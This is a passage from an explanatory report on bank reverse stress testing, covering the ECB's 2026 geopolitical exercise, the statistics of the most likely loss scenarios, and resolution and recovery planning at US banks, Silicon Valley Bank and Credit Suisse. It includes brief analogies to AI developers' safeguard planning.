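The lower endpoint may explain why several New Zealand banks settled on a combination of events, since one bad recession can take 3 points off a bank's capital ratio. The banks could choose the cause, so the geopolitical events in most of their scenarios give some support to the ECB's choice of theme. Those that included higher funding costs began to link capital and cash, which several euro area banks did not do.

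A deep endpoint also has drawbacks. It takes more events to reach, so managers can more easily call the scenario implausible, and it is harder to say which event the bank should prepare for. A bank could reasonably run one test that ends when its lenders leave and another that ends at the regulatory minimum.

### Did the banks see Hormuz coming?

In late February 2026, war broke out in the Gulf, and the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of it, closed. Oil passed $100 a barrel, according to *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, a paper from the financial software company FIS. The banks the ECB supervises were in the middle of an exercise on this sort of event, and about a quarter of them named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the strait, among their triggers. Other common triggers were a wider war in Ukraine, a trade conflict between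 China and the United States, and tension over Taiwan.

That quarter shows foresight only if the banks chose their scenarios before the fighting began. KPMG's *2026 ECB geopolitical stress test results* (2026) states that in most cases they had done so well before. Banks had notice of the theme from July 2025, when Buch told European lawmakers about it, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test* (2025) dates the formal announcement to 12 December.

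Any bank that decided after the strait closed could have added it then, so at most a quarter of the banks, or about 27, could have foreseen the closure.

Pielichata (2026) wrote in *Crisis?*, a trade press article from June, that ECB officials may well have felt vindicated by the war, but that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. American tariffs had dominated the news in 2025, when banks began to think about the exercise. These banks seem to have built their scenarios from the most recent trouble, as banks did before 2008.

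The ECB's published results contain an answer to this criticism. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to that bank, which need not be the most likely one. This is a fair defence of individual banks. A lender with most of its business near the Ukrainian border had good reason to write about Ukraine. Leaving out Hormuz was reasonable for a bank whose borrowers use little Gulf oil, but would have been a mistake for one that lends heavily to chemical plants. The ECB published only totals, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of bank left the strait out. The ECB's *Preparing for the unknown* (2026), a blog post from September, discusses the lessons of the exercise.

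Banks did better at predicting how a shock would reach them. KPMG found that in many scenarios, whatever the initial event, higher energy prices led to bankruptcies, unemployment and unpaid loans. A bank that had traced this chain from a war in Ukraine could reuse much of its analysis for a war in the Gulf.

The war also interrupted supplies of helium, synthetic polymers and urea, which farmers use as fertiliser. According to KPMG, few banks had the data to work out which of their borrowers depended on these materials. Banks know their borrowers' accounts but not who supplies those borrowers, and imagination cannot replace the missing data. An insurer has the same difficulty when it wants to know which of its customers share a cloud provider.

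It is too early to compare the banks' projected losses with the real ones. According to Becker, the ECB said in November that euro area banks were still robust but that the recent shocks might take some time to show up fully in their balance sheets.

A bank could also have limited the damage from choosing the wrong war by writing more than one scenario. The British rule calls for a range of circumstances, while the ECB's target required only one scenario from each bank. The 110 scenarios together covered Hormuz, Taiwan, Ukraine and tariffs, which is useful to the ECB, but a bank that wrote only about tariffs was prepared only for those. The ECB recommends that banks consider several scenarios in future.

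### Judging likelihood without a price

The ECB asked for plausible scenarios but, unlike the British rule, did not require banks to estimate how likely they were. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could determine what insurance against a geopolitical loss should cost, and that no such market exists.

A market price would help in estimating the chance of a scenario. If someone sold a contract for $4m that would pay $100m should the strait close next year, the seller presumably thought the chance of closure was below 4%, since sellers want to be paid for taking the risk. The bank could also buy the contract. But prices can be badly wrong about events that nobody has seen. Before 2007, insurance on super-senior tranches was cheap, and some of the insurers who sold it could not have paid the claims.

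A bank can often decide whether to reduce a risk without knowing its precise probability. Suppose the typical bank could cut its lending to energy-intensive firms by $10bn, at a cost of $100m a year in lost profit. In the scenario that takes it to 9%, those loans lose 16%, so the cut would save $1.6bn. On loan losses alone, the cut pays if the chance of the scenario in any year is above 1 in 16. Few banks would have thought the closure of a major shipping route that likely.

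But the bank's lenders leave at 9%. With the cut, the ratio stops falling at about 9.5%, because the bank has $1.6bn more capital and $10bn less in risk-weighted assets. If that prevents a run that would have cost shareholders their remaining $45bn, the cut is worth making whenever the chance of the scenario is above about 1 in 470. The managers then have to decide only whether the scenario is likelier than that, which is much easier than choosing a figure. The answer depends almost entirely on whether lenders really would leave at 9%, so checking that endpoint is a better use of time than refining the probability.

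## Calculating the most likely route to a given loss

In the typical bank's reverse test, the analyst found two sets of shocks that took the capital ratio to 9% and rejected one because it looked unbelievable. A computer can make that comparison if it has a statistical model of the shocks. *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) defines the problem as finding the combination of risk factors with the highest probability density among all those that produce a loss of at least l. Risk factors are the quantities that drive a firm's losses, such as energy prices and unemployment.

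### Measuring how unusual a combination is

The calculation needs a joint distribution, which describes how likely different combinations of factor values are. Because the factors vary continuously, any exact combination has a probability of zero, so analysts compare densities instead. The density at a point is the probability of landing in a tiny region around it, divided by the size of the region. If one scenario has twice the density of another, outcomes very close to it happen twice as often.

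Suppose the typical bank's losses over a year depend on the rises in energy prices and unemployment. Both are measured in standard deviations from their average, so a value of 2 means a rise twice the size of a typical yearly movement. Covariance measures how much two factors move together. For factors measured in standard deviations, it equals their correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. Here ρ is 0.5, so energy prices and unemployment tend to rise together, but not reliably.

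If the factors follow a normal distribution, the density at a point (x₁, x₂) depends only on its distance d from the average, using a measure of distance that allows for the correlation:

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Statisticians call d the Mahalanobis distance. The density is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so it falls quickly as d grows. A year in which both factors rise by 2 has a distance of 2.3. A year in which energy prices rise by 2 and unemployment falls by 2 has a distance of 4, which makes it about 200 times less likely, although each factor moves just as far.

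### The formula

Each standard deviation rise in energy prices costs the bank $3bn and each standard deviation rise in unemployment costs it $2bn, so its loss is 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two rises in standard deviations. This can be written as a′x, where a = (3, 2). The covariance matrix S has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The loss threshold l is $13.08bn, enough to cut the bank's CET1 ratio from 12% to about 9.4%.

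The most likely route must lose exactly l. If a scenario loses more, the analyst can move it slightly towards the average, which makes it more likely and still leaves a large enough loss. The problem is therefore to find the point on the line a′x = l with the smallest distance, where distance is the square root of x′S⁻¹x. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the answer must have the form x = kSa for some number k. Since a′x must equal l, k is l/(a′Sa), and the most likely route is

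x* = Sa · l / (a′Sa)

The variance of the loss is a′Sa. Substituting x* into the distance gives d = l / √(a′Sa), which is the threshold divided by the standard deviation of the loss.

For the bank, Sa is (3 + 0.5 × 2, 0.5 × 3 + 2) = (4, 3.5), and a′Sa is 3 × 4 + 2 × 3.5 = 19. The standard deviation of the loss is √19, or $4.36bn. The most likely route to a loss of $13.08bn is (4, 3.5) × 13.08/19, or about (2.75, 2.41), at a distance of 3. A normal variable has about a 1 in 740 chance of being at least 3 standard deviations above its average, so that is the bank's chance of losing $13.08bn or more in a year.

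Other routes cost the same amount:

| Route to a $13.08bn loss | Energy prices | Unemployment | Distance | Density relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 2.75 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 1 |
| Equal shocks | 2.62 | 2.62 | 3.02 | 0.94 |
| Energy prices only | 4.36 | 0 | 5.03 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Unemployment only | 0 | 6.54 | 7.55 | 1 in 27 billion |

Raising one factor alone gives an absurd route, as in the typical bank's earlier test. Equal shocks are almost as likely as the best answer, so the best answer's exact figures matter little. Glasserman and colleagues warn that relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one, can mislead.

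### What the assumed correlation does

The analyst has to estimate the correlation, and the answer depends on it.

| Correlation | Most likely route | Distance | Chance of losing $13.08bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (3.74, 0.93) | 4.94 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 0 | (3.02, 2.01) | 3.63 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.5 | (2.75, 2.41) | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.9 | (2.64, 2.58) | 2.68 | 1 in 270 |

If the analyst assumes that the factors are unrelated when their correlation is really 0.5, the route barely changes but the calculated probability of the loss is almost ten times too low, so the route is more reliable than the probability. Anyone who multiplies the chances of two bad events together also assumes that the events are unrelated. An AI developer makes this assumption if it multiplies the failure rates of safeguards that a single weakness could defeat.

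Even a correct correlation may not be enough, because two factors can be loosely related in ordinary years and closely related in terrible ones. Under a normal distribution, extreme values of two factors become nearly independent unless the correlation is perfect. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a simulated reinsurance market of 30 firms exposed to 10 insured risks, in which extreme losses on different risks tended to occur together. Deo then modelled the market with a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how factors move together, separately from how each behaves alone, and the Gaussian one uses the normal distribution's pattern. The model had the correct distribution for each risk, but in 100,000 draws it produced no loss above the true 1-in-1,000 level, when there should have been about 100.

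### Fat tails

Financial data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Student's t distribution is a common alternative, and its tails get fatter as its degrees of freedom (ν) decrease. With five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviations and correlation, the chance that the bank loses at least $13.08bn rises from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 170.

The most likely route stays the same, as Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) prove for any loss function in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*. With S fixed, the density still falls steadily as distance grows, so the nearest point is still the most likely. The analyst can again be more confident in the route than in its probability.

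Glasserman and colleagues developed a way to estimate the route without fitting a full distribution. They take the past periods in which the portfolio lost at least l and average the factor movements in them. This average estimates the most likely route if the tails are normal, but overshoots it if they are fat, because many of the losses beyond l are then much larger than l. For very large losses under a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, they correct the average by multiplying it by (ν − 1)/ν. Five to seven degrees of freedom often fit market data, which gives a multiplier between 0.80 and 0.86. If the average movements were (3.5, 3.0) and ν were 5, the estimated route would be (2.8, 2.4). The method cannot be used directly for a loss larger than any on record, because there are no periods to average.

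Density also depends on how the analyst measures the factors. Suppose the logarithm of the oil price follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, centred on a price of $80. The most likely logarithm corresponds to $80, but the most likely price in dollars is about $73, because converting logarithms to dollars stretches the scale unevenly. Converting dollars to euros at a fixed rate would not change the most likely scenario. An analyst should therefore say which scale the "most likely" scenario refers to, and check whether another reasonable scale changes it.

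### Losses that do not rise in a straight line

The formula assumes that twice the shock causes twice the loss, but loans do not behave this way. In the model that Hurlin and colleagues propose for company loans, shocks add to the logarithm of the odds of default. If a borrower starts with a 2% chance of default and each shock adds 1 to that logarithm, the chance rises to 5% after one shock, 13% after two and 29% after three.

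Hurlin and colleagues' model is designed for the ECB's geopolitical exercise. One risk factor is an index of geopolitical tension, which could be based on counts of newspaper articles about wars and threats. The others are ordinary economic variables. The model turns these into default rates and recoveries, then into a severe loss on the portfolio, and finally into a CET1 ratio. It also allows risk-weighted assets to rise as borrowers weaken. No formula gives the answer directly, so a computer searches for the nearest scenario that takes the ratio below the chosen level. They recommend starting the search from many different points, because it can stop at a scenario that is nearer than similar ones but not the nearest overall.

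The framework has not yet been applied to a bank's actual loans, and the paper sets its loss target incorrectly. It treats the ECB's 300 basis points as a 3% fall in the starting ratio rather than a fall of 3 percentage points. For the typical bank, this means a loss of $1.8bn instead of $15bn.

Hurlin and colleagues give each scenario a plausibility score, which is the probability of a combination of shocks at least as far from the average. A board could easily mistake this score for the chance of the loss. At a distance of 3 with two factors, the score is about 1 in 90, while the chance of the loss in the simple case is 1 in 740. The score is higher because it counts unusual movements in every direction, including falls in energy prices and unemployment that would help the bank. With ten factors, the score at the same distance is 53%.

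### Several routes to the same loss

A single most likely scenario is a poor summary when a firm can fail in very different ways. If half of a portfolio's worst days came when the Canadian dollar rose 2% and half when it fell 2%, averaging those days would give a scenario with no currency movement and probably no loss.

Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, found a similar pattern in real data on a bank's currency portfolios, using 3,078 daily observations from August 2008 to June 2020. One portfolio depended on five currencies, including the Canadian dollar, the Australian dollar and the Mexican peso. Most of the time, it lost money when the Canadian exchange-rate measure rose. In a second group of days, mainly from December 2015 to February 2016 and from March to June 2020, it lost money when the measure fell.

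Zhou and Nolde looked for the most likely route to a loss that the portfolio exceeded on 1% of days. The Glasserman method, applied to all the days together, gave a scenario between the two patterns in the data. The estimated loss in that scenario was below the threshold, as was its entire 95% confidence interval, so the scenario was not severe enough. Their own method, applied to all the days, gave a scenario close to the more common pattern and missed the other one. They therefore split the days into two groups and estimated a scenario for each.

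Even with the split, the bank still has to work out why the pattern reversed. It may have switched from holding Canadian dollars to betting against them, in which case only the scenario that matches its current position is relevant. If the reversal came from the markets, the bank needs both scenarios.

Zhou and Nolde's method uses vine copulas, which build up the relationship among many factors from relationships between pairs. Each pair can have its own pattern, so the yen and the peso need not behave alike in a crisis. The method also uses all the data, while the Glasserman estimate uses only the worst days. In a simulation with 3,000 observations, about 30 of them beyond the threshold, the Glasserman estimates had typical errors of 8% and 13% for the two factors, compared with about 2% and 5% for the vine method, even though the simulated data met all the Glasserman method's assumptions.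 The vine method was more precise, but it relies on a fitted model to describe the extremes.

Hurlin and colleagues deal with multiple routes by keeping every scenario that breaches the capital threshold and is nearly as likely as the most likely one. From this set they pick a short list, typically five to 12 scenarios, by repeatedly adding the one that differs most from those already chosen. The equal-shocks route in the bank example would be in the set, but probably not on the short list, because it is so similar to the most likely route.

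### Other ways to pose the problem

An analyst can also fix the level of plausibility and look for the worst loss. For insurers, *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency* (McNeil and Smith, 2012) defines a set of plausible scenarios and chooses the one that leaves the insurer with the lowest net assets, called the "least solvent likely event". It measures plausibility by half-space depth. With two factors, a point's depth is the smallest probability that lies on one side of any line through it. If the bank counts as plausible every scenario with a depth of at least 1 in 740, its least solvent likely event is (2.75, 2.41), the same answer as before. With skewed data, depth and density generally define different sets of plausible scenarios, according to *On the computation of multivariate scenario sets*.

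Another variant, in Sparviero and Viola's *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2025), fixes a fall in one market and calculates the most likely movements in the others. If energy prices rise by 3 in the bank example, the most likely rise in unemployment is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the loss is $12bn. Sparviero and Viola call this reverse stress testing, but the calculation starts from a shock rather than a failure, so it is better suited to completing a scenario for an ordinary stress test. They convert a long fall into equal daily falls, so a 30% fall over 60 trading days becomes about 0.6% a day. Shares fall by that much on many ordinary days, which may be a poor guide to how other markets behave in a crash. The method also allows weekly or monthly returns, which would reduce this problem.

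In *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2023) take a model of an insurer's claims over time and find the smallest change to its probabilities, rather than a single scenario, that would produce a given stress. For example, an insurer with 10,000 simulated years could ask what would turn its 1-in-200 loss into a 1-in-100 loss. The smallest change doubles the probability of each of the 50 worst years and slightly reduces the probability of the others. The insurer can then look at what those 50 years have in common. In the paper's stressed model, the frequency and size of claims depend on the time and on the insurer's losses so far.

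Deo's own method is for losses larger than any in the data. As the loss threshold rises, the factors behind such losses cluster more tightly around the most likely routes, so Deo stretches ordinary observations outwards along the patterns they already show. The largest factor grows by a chosen multiple and smaller ones by less. With a multiple of 2, the observation (8, 2) becomes (16, 2.8). The analyst keeps the stretched observations whose losses exceed the threshold. In the simulated market, 1,000 observations or fewer were enough to reproduce the true pattern of extreme losses. But the method assumes that an unprecedented loss would come from a more extreme version of a pattern already in the data, and it cannot find a cause that is not reflected there.

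### What the method needs

All these methods need a joint distribution of the risk factors, or data to estimate one from, and a loss function, which gives the loss for each combination of factors. A bank usually has both in some form, from economic data and its own loan records. Zhou and Nolde had no explicit loss function, but the bank's valuation model gave the loss for each day, so they could estimate one.

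When nothing comparable has happened, the joint distribution is unknown. An AI developer could use an epidemiological model to estimate deaths from the release of an engineered virus, which would supply part of the loss function. But it would have to guess how closely misuse of its AI model, failure of its safeguards and a successful release are related. That guess could greatly change the result, since changing the correlation from −0.5 to 0.9 in the two-factor example made the loss almost 10,000 times more likely. The developer can still search for combinations of events that would cause the catastrophe, as a bank's staff do when they list routes to failure in a workshop, but it has to rank them by argument and evidence about each step.

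## Planning from assumed failure: recovery plans and living wills

A reverse stress test can give managers a believable account of how their bank would fail. Regulators also require large banks to plan what they and the authorities would do as those events unfolded. In a recovery plan, a bank lists the steps it would take to save itself while its managers are still in charge. A resolution plan, or living will, starts from the assumption that those steps have failed and sets out how to restructure the bank or wind it up without damaging the rest of the financial system.

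### Who has to write which plan

In the United States, section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires resolution plans from large bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. The rule covers all those with at least $250bn of assets and some with $100bn or more, according to a Federal Reserve letter to Citigroup (2024). Each company must show how it could go through bankruptcy within a reasonable time and without serious harm to American financial stability. The Federal Reserve reviews the plans with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks. If both agencies find a plan "not credible" and the company does not fix it, they can impose tougher requirements.

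An insured bank cannot itself go through bankruptcy, so the FDIC takes it over when it fails. According to the law firm Freshfields, the FDIC has had a separate rule since 2012 under which the insured banks file their own plans.

Under the European Union's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, the bank writes the recovery plan, but a public resolution authority writes the resolution plan. Britain does the same, with the Bank of England as the resolution authority. An American bank, which writes its own resolution plan, knows its business better than any official does, but it also has a reason to write whatever will pass the review with the least effort.

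The European Banking Authority, which drafts common standards for EU supervisors, issued guidelines in 2014 on testing recovery plans. A bank must test its plan against at least three scenarios: one in which only the bank is in trouble, one in which the whole market is, and one that combines the two. Each must be bad enough that the bank would fail unless its recovery actions worked. The guidelines recommend a reverse stress test as the starting point. This is a harder standard than the ECB's 2026 exercise, in which most banks could lose 300 basis points and still meet their requirements.

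### Inside a recovery plan

A recovery plan sets trigger levels for indicators such as the CET1 ratio, daily withdrawals or the bank's cost of borrowing. When the bank crosses one, staff must tell named executives, who decide within a set time whether to act. No action follows automatically, so a bank can cross a trigger and do nothing, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its interest-rate limits. Similarly, an AI developer that promises to halt a dangerous system has to decide in advance who may give the order.

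The plan then lists the bank's options, with how long each would take and how much money it should bring in. Suppose a recession has reduced the typical bank's ratio to 8.4%, which is $42bn of capital against $500bn of risk-weighted assets. The bank plans to issue new shares and sell its fund-management business.

| Option | Time needed | Capital gained in the plan | Capital gained if stress halves it |
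|---|---|---|---|
| Issue shares | 3 months | $6bn | $3bn |
| Sell the fund-management business | 9 months | $4bn | $2bn |
| Total | | $10bn | $5bn |
| CET1 ratio afterwards | | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Halving the price of the business would do more damage than the table shows. If the bank's accounts value the business at $2bn and the plan assumes a price of $6bn, the bank gains $4bn of capital. At $3bn, it gains only $1bn, and its ratio reaches 9.2%. A low price is likely if many banks sell at once, which the ECB found they planned to do.

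The timing is a bigger problem. The plan starts only when the bank's ratio reaches 8.4%, but in the earlier example the funds that lend to the bank leave if the ratio falls to 9%. The ratio falls by about 2 percentage points a year during the recession, so it would drop about 1.5 points in the nine months the sale takes. To have the money before the ratio reaches 9%, the bank must start selling at 10.5%, about eight months into the recession. Its managers would then have to give up a profitable business while the bank was still 6 points above its legal minimum.

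A capital trigger also doesn't help if the bank's problem is cash. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, although clients had withdrawn more than 100bn Swiss francs in the previous three months. Its liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with its expected net outflows over 30 days of stress, was about 150% a few days before it collapsed. A bank needs some triggers that respond within hours, such as the amount its largest depositors have withdrawn since the morning.

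Standard recovery options, such as selling assets and issuing shares, can make matters worse. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21bn of bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and wanted to raise $2.25bn by selling shares. It announced the share sale before it had raised most of the money. Depositors took the news as a sign of distress and began a run the next day. A useful plan would cover how to line up investors before telling the public, and what to do if the news leaked.

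### Inside a resolution plan, and the five that failed in 2016

In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced their findings on the resolution plans that the eight largest American banks had filed the year before. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* lists five banks whose plans both agencies found not credible or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy. These five banks had until 1 October to correct their "deficiencies", meaning weaknesses that could make a plan unworkable.

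| Bank | Deficiencies |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | Estimates of cash needs; triggers |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Shared services; a flawed strategy for a temporary "bridge" bank; company structure |
| JPMorgan Chase | Estimates of cash needs; company structure and sale options; derivatives; triggers |
| State Street | Shared services; company structure; capital; estimates of cash needs |
| Wells Fargo | Serious errors in the plan; shared services and the ability to sell off regions; company structure |

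A resolution plan has to identify the bank's critical functions, those whose interruption would hurt the wider economy. Processing payments is one. Another is holding securities for investors, as State Street and Bank of New York Mellon do, because the investors could not trade if the records became unavailable. These functions depend on shared services such as computer systems and payroll. If one subsidiary runs the computers for the whole group, selling or closing it could stop payments in the rest of the group. The agencies told three banks to map which services each business depended on. They also told State Street and Wells Fargo that it was not enough to state that the bank and its subsidiaries provided all the services.

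A big bank is a group of many legal entities, and each can fail separately. The agencies wanted the banks to arrange these entities so that an authority could sell or close parts of the group without breaking the rest. They also told JPMorgan to identify possible buyers for the parts it proposed to sell and to analyse what might prevent each sale.

The plan must also determine who takes the losses. Suppose the typical bank's parent company has $60bn of CET1 capital and has sold $40bn of bonds to long-term investors. A net loss of $50bn leaves $10bn of capital, a ratio of 2%. If the authorities turn the $40bn of bonds into shares, the bank has $50bn of capital and a ratio of 10%. The old shareholders lose nearly everything and the bondholders become the main owners, but depositors keep their money and the branches open as usual. This conversion is called a bail-in, and regulators call the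 strategy "single point of entry" because only the parent fails. In the American version, the parent passes its spare cash and capital down to the subsidiaries and then goes into bankruptcy.

That money has to reach the right subsidiary. Suppose a parent places $20bn in its American bank and $20bn in its London trading firm, and the London firm then needs $30bn. The group has enough in total, but the London firm is $10bn short, and American regulators may not let the American bank send it money. If the parent keeps all $40bn, it can send the money where it is needed, but only if it does so before spending it on something else. Bank of America and JPMorgan both had poor models of how much each subsidiary would need.

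Triggers matter here for the same reason as in a recovery plan. If the subsidiaries will need $25bn, and the parent has $35bn but is losing $3bn a day, the parent must file for bankruptcy within three days. JPMorgan's plan relied on filing in time, but the agencies found its triggers insufficiently developed and asked for clearly defined ones, tied to specific actions and to forecasts of the capital and cash the group would need after filing.

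Derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, are the hardest part of a failed bank to wind up. A bank often has contracts that offset each other. It might owe one client $100m and be due $100m from another, both payable over ten years. If the bank fails, the first client may be able to end the contract and demand the money at once, while the second keeps paying yearly. The bank must then find $100m immediately, and it has lost the contract that protected it against changes in interest rates. It can close or sell its contracts over several months, which costs money because buyers charge to take them on, or let them run until they expire.

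JPMorgan planned to shrink its derivatives business in an orderly way. The agencies found that it had not supported this strategy well enough and had no contingency plan. They asked for an estimate of the cost of winding down the contracts if the trading companies could not keep or regain an investment-grade credit rating.

The agencies were less united about the other three banks. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Citigroup's plan had "shortcomings", weaknesses that raise questions about a plan but are less serious than deficiencies. The threat of penalties led banks to improve their plans. In December 2016 the agencies accepted corrections from four of the five banks whose plans they had jointly rejected, and restricted Wells Fargo's expansion until it fixed its remaining deficiencies.

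### Testing a plan on a different failure

By 2023 the agencies cared less about a plan's written strategy than about whether the bank could carry it out. While reviewing that year's plans, they asked Citigroup to simulate winding down its derivatives using different scenario inputs from those in its own plan. Citigroup had to run the simulation quickly, and then again after it had time to check the data.

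Citigroup's systems could not incorporate the new scenario properly, and poor data contributed to materially inaccurate estimates of how much capital and cash the wind-down would need. The plan therefore worked, at best, for the failure the bank had imagined. A bank cannot know in advance which failure it will face, so testing its plan with changed inputs is probably more informative than anything written in the plan.

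The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) reported weaknesses at Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan as well as Citigroup. According to Bloomberg (2024), JPMorgan could not update some economic conditions when calculating its needs, Bank of America's plan would not work for some derivatives, and Goldman Sachs had not fully captured how complex its portfolio was.

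The FDIC classed Citigroup's weakness as a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve classed it as a shortcoming. When the agencies disagree, the milder finding stands. Hill (2024), in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, wrote that he voted against the FDIC's majority because Citigroup was already under several enforcement actions over its data and was working through a long programme to fix them. He objected to the penalty but did not dispute that the bank's data were poor.

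For the 2025 plans, the agencies asked Citigroup to assume that its subsidiaries needed more money in resolution than the group had available. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), Citigroup identified the shortfall and found several ways to cover it, including faster asset sales, delaying less important payments and borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks. The exercise showed that Citigroup could find a gap, tell its directors and move money to fill it. It could not show that Citigroup would find buyers for its assets, and one of the options relies on an official lender.

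The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) announced in May that the agencies had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. All four derivatives weaknesses from 2023 were resolved. But a shortcoming in Citigroup's 2021 plan, over unreliable data, was still open, and the agencies do not expect to close it until the bank fixes problems that led to a Federal Reserve order in October 2020.

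Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the letters. He called the process "seriously flawed" and doubted that it added much value, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). He objected that regulators had turned guidance into binding requirements without letting banks comment. That procedural complaint is fair, but the record contradicts his doubt about the value of the process. The agencies found errors in the derivatives calculations of four of the country's largest banks, and the banks corrected them within two years.

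### Silicon Valley Bank's three-month-old plan

Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, under the FDIC's rule for insured banks, and failed in March 2023. The FDIC normally closes a bank after business hours on a Friday and has a buyer ready by Monday. It had to take over Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday morning and could not complete a sale over the weekend.

The FDIC first set up a temporary institution to pay insured depositors. On Sunday the government invoked a legal exception that let the FDIC protect all deposits, most of which were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On Monday the FDIC moved the business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it ran itself. Two weeks later, First Citizens agreed to buy the deposits and about $72bn of loans at a discount of $16.5bn. The FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20bn.

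The plan prevented none of this, but three months was too little time for it to change much. A plan can lead a bank to simplify itself years before a crisis, or it can give officials the facts they need when the bank fails, such as which systems run the accounts and which staff must stay. The FDIC now wants the plans mainly for those facts. It eased its requirements in 2025, and RegReport's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025) quotes the agency's aim of getting the information most critical to a "rapid, low-cost" resolution.

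In June 2026 the FDIC proposed a broader change. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that the proposal would remove more than half of the required content and concentrate on operational information instead of strategy. Seay (2026), of S&P Global, quotes the FDIC's criticism that the existing rule had produced "lengthy narrative plans". The threshold for filing would rise from $50bn to $100bn in assets, exempting 16 of the 48 banks covered, according to National Mortgage News. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, the three large American banks that failed in the spring of 2023, all had more than $100bn, so banks of their size would still have to file. KPMG (2026) notes that the FDIC has already exempted banks from some filings before the rule is final.

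The shift makes sense for an insured bank, because the FDIC chooses a strategy when the bank fails, according to who is bidding. But an honest discussion of strategy could have exposed a problem at Silicon Valley Bank that a list of systems would not. Anyone buying the whole bank would have had to recognise the $15bn of losses on its bonds. If managers had been required to name a buyer, they might have noticed that the bank would be hard to sell and started reducing those losses while they could.

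This proposal does not cover the Dodd-Frank plans for holding companies. However, in May 2026 Hill, by then the FDIC's chairman, wrote in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he expected to work with the Federal Reserve on reconsidering parts of that process too.

### Credit Suisse had a plan, and the authorities chose a merger

Credit Suisse had been preparing for its own failure for years. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had approved its recovery plan more than once and said that Credit Suisse and its larger rival UBS had "significantly reduced obstacles" to resolving them, according to Reuters' *UBS and Credit Suisse Make Further Progress in Emergency Plans*. Credit Suisse had also taken recovery measures late in 2022, when it raised 4bn francs by selling shares and began to sell parts of its investment bank.

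Withdrawals from Credit Suisse continued, and accelerated in March 2023 after the American bank failures. Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators' Power to Intervene* (2026) reports that depositors took out money so fast that even emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank fell short. The Swiss government later found that the loans fell short partly because Credit Suisse had too little collateral ready to pledge.

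A central bank lends against assets that it can seize if the borrower does not repay. Before lending, it must check the assets' value and its legal right to them. Suppose the typical bank has $150bn of company loans and the central bank lends 70 cents for each dollar of collateral. If the bank has prepared all the loans in advance, it can borrow $105bn. If it has prepared only $30bn, it can borrow $21bn, about half of the $40bn that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew in one day. The other loans may be just as sound, but lawyers would need weeks to check them.

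On 19 March the authorities announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3bn francs. They had a bail-in ready, which would have converted bonds into shares as in the example above. But no country had done this to a globally important bank, and the authorities feared that trying it during a panic would spread the trouble abroad. The merger needed emergency legislation, a government guarantee for central bank loans and another against some of UBS's losses, all of which the planners had meant to make unnecessary.

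Defenders of resolution planning can point to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies. It concluded in October 2023 that the preparations had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the merger. That alternative was useful even though the authorities did not take it, because it meant they did not have to accept whatever terms UBS offered. Private investors in one class of Credit Suisse's bonds also absorbed about 16bn francs of losses, although a Swiss court ruled in 2025 that FINMA had no legal basis for ordering this.

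The argument is reasonable but hard to test. The authorities never carried out the bail-in, so nobody knows whether it would have calmed depositors. Converting bonds repairs a bank's capital, but Credit Suisse was failing because people were taking out their cash.

### What Switzerland changed

FINMA stopped approving UBS's recovery and emergency plans while the bank absorbed Credit Suisse. BusinessWorld's *Regulator tells UBS to strengthen crisis plans* (2024) quotes FINMA's conclusion that the crisis showed a need for "additional options for action". The emergency plan, a Swiss requirement, sets out how a bank would keep its critical functions in Switzerland running. FINMA (2025) later found that UBS's emergency plan largely met the legal requirements but was not executable, because UBS had not integrated it well enough with the plan for resolving the whole group.

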